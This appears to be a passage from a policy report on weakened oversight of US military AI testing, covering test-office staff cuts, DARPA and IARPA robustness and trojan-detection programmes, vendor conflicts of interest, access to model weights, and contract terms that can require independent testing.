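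Accounts of the office's size before the cuts differ. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff, including military personnel, while Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) has the most detailed figures, and the authorised civilian positions it lists add up to 89.

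| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

For AI, which positions were lost matters more than the total. The cyber unit, whose work is closest to red teaming, has almost recovered. The land unit, which presumably covers armoured vehicles and supply trucks, has about a quarter of its former positions. Defense News also reports that the office lost a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, along with deputy directors roughly equal in rank to a two-star general. Officials junior to those deputies may find it harder to tell a general that a vehicle isn't ready.

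The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled the programme. Even so, there are now about 3.8 programmes for each civilian position, up from 3.0. Staff told GAO that they had to cover programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. GAO did not identify a case where this had happened.

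Programmes on a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, get less scrutiny. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but by February 2026 it covered only 15 of about 110. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," meaning that soldiers are in more danger if they wait years for equipment. His argument is serious, but it depends on the equipment working when an enemy interferes with it.

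In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade wrote that the office had "maintained its objectivity and independence". He also wrote that testers should greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developer and operational tests. Combining tests saves time and can reveal faults earlier. It could also make an operational test less independent if the contractor influences the conditions.

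### The effect on AI testing

By late 2026 nobody had published a measurement of what the cuts did to AI testing. Four months before Hegseth's memo, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that the office already lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI. In DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the office still asks for specialists in software and data analysis to test AI-enabled systems, and for more people on the Pentagon's cyber red teams. It also plans to study which skills testers across the Pentagon lost in recent cuts.

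Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, sees the cuts as a sign that the Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster and with less rigour. Her interpretation fits Hegseth's statements. But the smaller staff and the abolished directorate are only indirect evidence that AI testing was lost, and the recovery of the cyber unit is some evidence against it.

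It has also become harder to check. Congress ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, and DOT&E had missed the deadline as of May 2026. In July the Pentagon removed 25 years of the office's annual reports from public view, because an enemy could use AI to assemble unclassified details into a list of weaknesses. In mid-August POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, found that the files were still online, although the links to them had gone.

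### Targets set too early, or not at all

DARPA set numerical targets for GARD before its testers had measured the baselines, and even a perfect defence could not have met some of those targets. It also set SABER's targets for improving the ARTE score before the first experiment. The effect of these decisions on the research is undocumented. DARPA has never published whether the GARD teams met their targets, and there is no public evidence that any team chose easier work to reach one.

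In TrojAI, performers spent time adjusting their detectors' probabilities to suit the scoring formula. They did this because of how IARPA measured success, not because it had set the target too high, and IARPA later changed the measure.

Auditors have better evidence of the opposite mistake in purchasing, which is setting too few requirements. Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, finds objects in imagery and video. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon first funded it without clear requirements because it wanted the technology quickly, and then couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. A later GAO survey covered ten military uses of AI. In four of them, respondents said that no requirement matched the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three respondents weren't sure whether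 anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. Ten cases cannot represent the whole department, which reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

Maven's managers eventually gave several vendors small contracts, tested what each produced, and only then committed to larger purchases, with performance requirements in the follow-on contracts. A research agency could similarly measure its baseline before setting a target.

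### Tools and offices that don't last

DARPA planned four years for GARD and two for SABER. A short programme encourages people to finish but gives them less reason to build something that others can maintain. The contractor has retired GARD's original Armory in favour of a successor, but IBM gave the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox to an open-source foundation in 2020, early in the programme. One retired tool is not enough evidence that short programmes usually leave their tools without anyone to maintain them.

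There is better evidence that agencies lost what they learned from buying AI. GAO found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies had no policy requiring officials to record those lessons. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, dropped a system that looked for signs of suicide risk in survey responses because the improvement didn't justify the cost. Staff kept no record of what they had learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons from its AI purchases.

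The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office is the natural long-term owner of the Pentagon's AI testing tools, but it has changed often. It replaced an earlier AI centre in 2022 and lost its direct line to the deputy secretary in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research chief. By November 2026 it had become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts wanted the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published.

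Auditors have criticised its capacity too:

- The Pentagon's inspector general found it late in developing AI policy, according to DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The DoD Office of Inspector General had also intended to examine how it bought and developed AI, but narrowed the review to strategy and policy.
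- The office's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes it. By February 2026 the office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.
- The office was unlikely to fill the other seven while it restructured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the same audit. Its council for coordinating this work also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025.

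These incentives make it less likely that someone will keep a testing tool up to date and persuade programme offices to use it, but they do not show that a particular test went wrong.

### Selling the AI and the test

A company that sells both AI and the means of testing it has a reason to prefer tests its products pass. IBM and Google both sell AI, and both contributed tools or training material to GARD. But their contributions are public, so competitors can check them for favouritism, and nobody seems to have reported any. DARPA also barred organisations from holding GARD contracts for both building and testing. The distortion is therefore only inferred from incentives, and in GARD's case the inference is fairly weak.

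The concern is stronger when a seller tests its own product and the government relies on the results. DOT&E intends to use contractors' test data in its operational assessments. The data may be very useful, since a contractor can run thousands of trials that the government could never afford. But the contractor decides what to test, and could honestly report excellent results from trials that never included an attack.

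The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared infrastructure for military AI, has a separate contract for test and evaluation services. This helps if the testing company has no stake in the models. But testing companies want repeat business, and a programme office that chooses its own tester may prefer one that doesn't cause delays.

### Weights, data and who asked for them

Testers need a model's weights to run white-box attacks and detectors like TrojAI's. But developers of closed models such as Claude usually give customers access only through their own interfaces, as CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes.

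It is unclear what the Pentagon received under its four agreements of July 2025. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, told DefenseScoop that he would have liked to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights. He also criticised the announcement for referring to "risk management practices" without mentioning test and evaluation.

Bot Mutiny reports a more direct complaint from GAO's survey of ten uses of AI, in which an Air Force respondent said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This is some evidence that vendors' models arrive without information a tester would want, but it is one response, reported second-hand. It doesn't show that a vendor refused a tester's request, and the Air Force may not have asked for the information in its contract.

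Buyers sometimes fail to ask for the rights they need. The federal disaster agency, FEMA, bought a system that assesses damage from aerial images, then found it could not share the results with other federal and state agencies because it had not obtained the rights to do so. Maven's managers held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff to work out which rights they needed, and afterwards still wanted more training. The Pentagon also disrupted its own testers' access to test data for about two months, when Hegseth ended DOT&E's contractor support and work on one contract stopped.

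### What a contract can demand

Procurement also gives a tester power that the civilian AI safety institutes lack, because the institutes depend on companies volunteering their models. A defence ministry can refuse to pay until the supplier provides the weights, meets a deadline and lets an independent team attack the system. It can also reject a model that it isn't allowed to test, just as the Army rejected a proposal to license targeting AI for its new infantry combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet.

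American guidance on buying AI, written for federal agencies in general, already includes one of TrojAI's best practices, which is that vendors should not have access to the test data in an agency's independent evaluation. It also encourages agencies to test products before signing a contract, when buyers have the most bargaining power.

An agency can easily lose the power to require testing. FEMA had too little time to negotiate a new contract for an AI disaster-planning system, so it used an existing one, which left it unable to require the vendor to test the system after the award. Another agency acquired a chatbot that nobody had written a requirement for, because a vendor had added it to maintenance software. NIST staff told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet, so an official cannot simply name a standard in the contract. Somebody has to design the test, and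 all five agencies that GAO examined were short of technical experts.

The Pentagon's flexible agreements with the four AI companies could in principle include very strong testing terms, because the two sides can negotiate almost anything. GAO has warned that such agreements could also reduce accountability and transparency. The Pentagon may have secured access as good as what companies voluntarily give the civilian center at NIST, but it has not published the terms.
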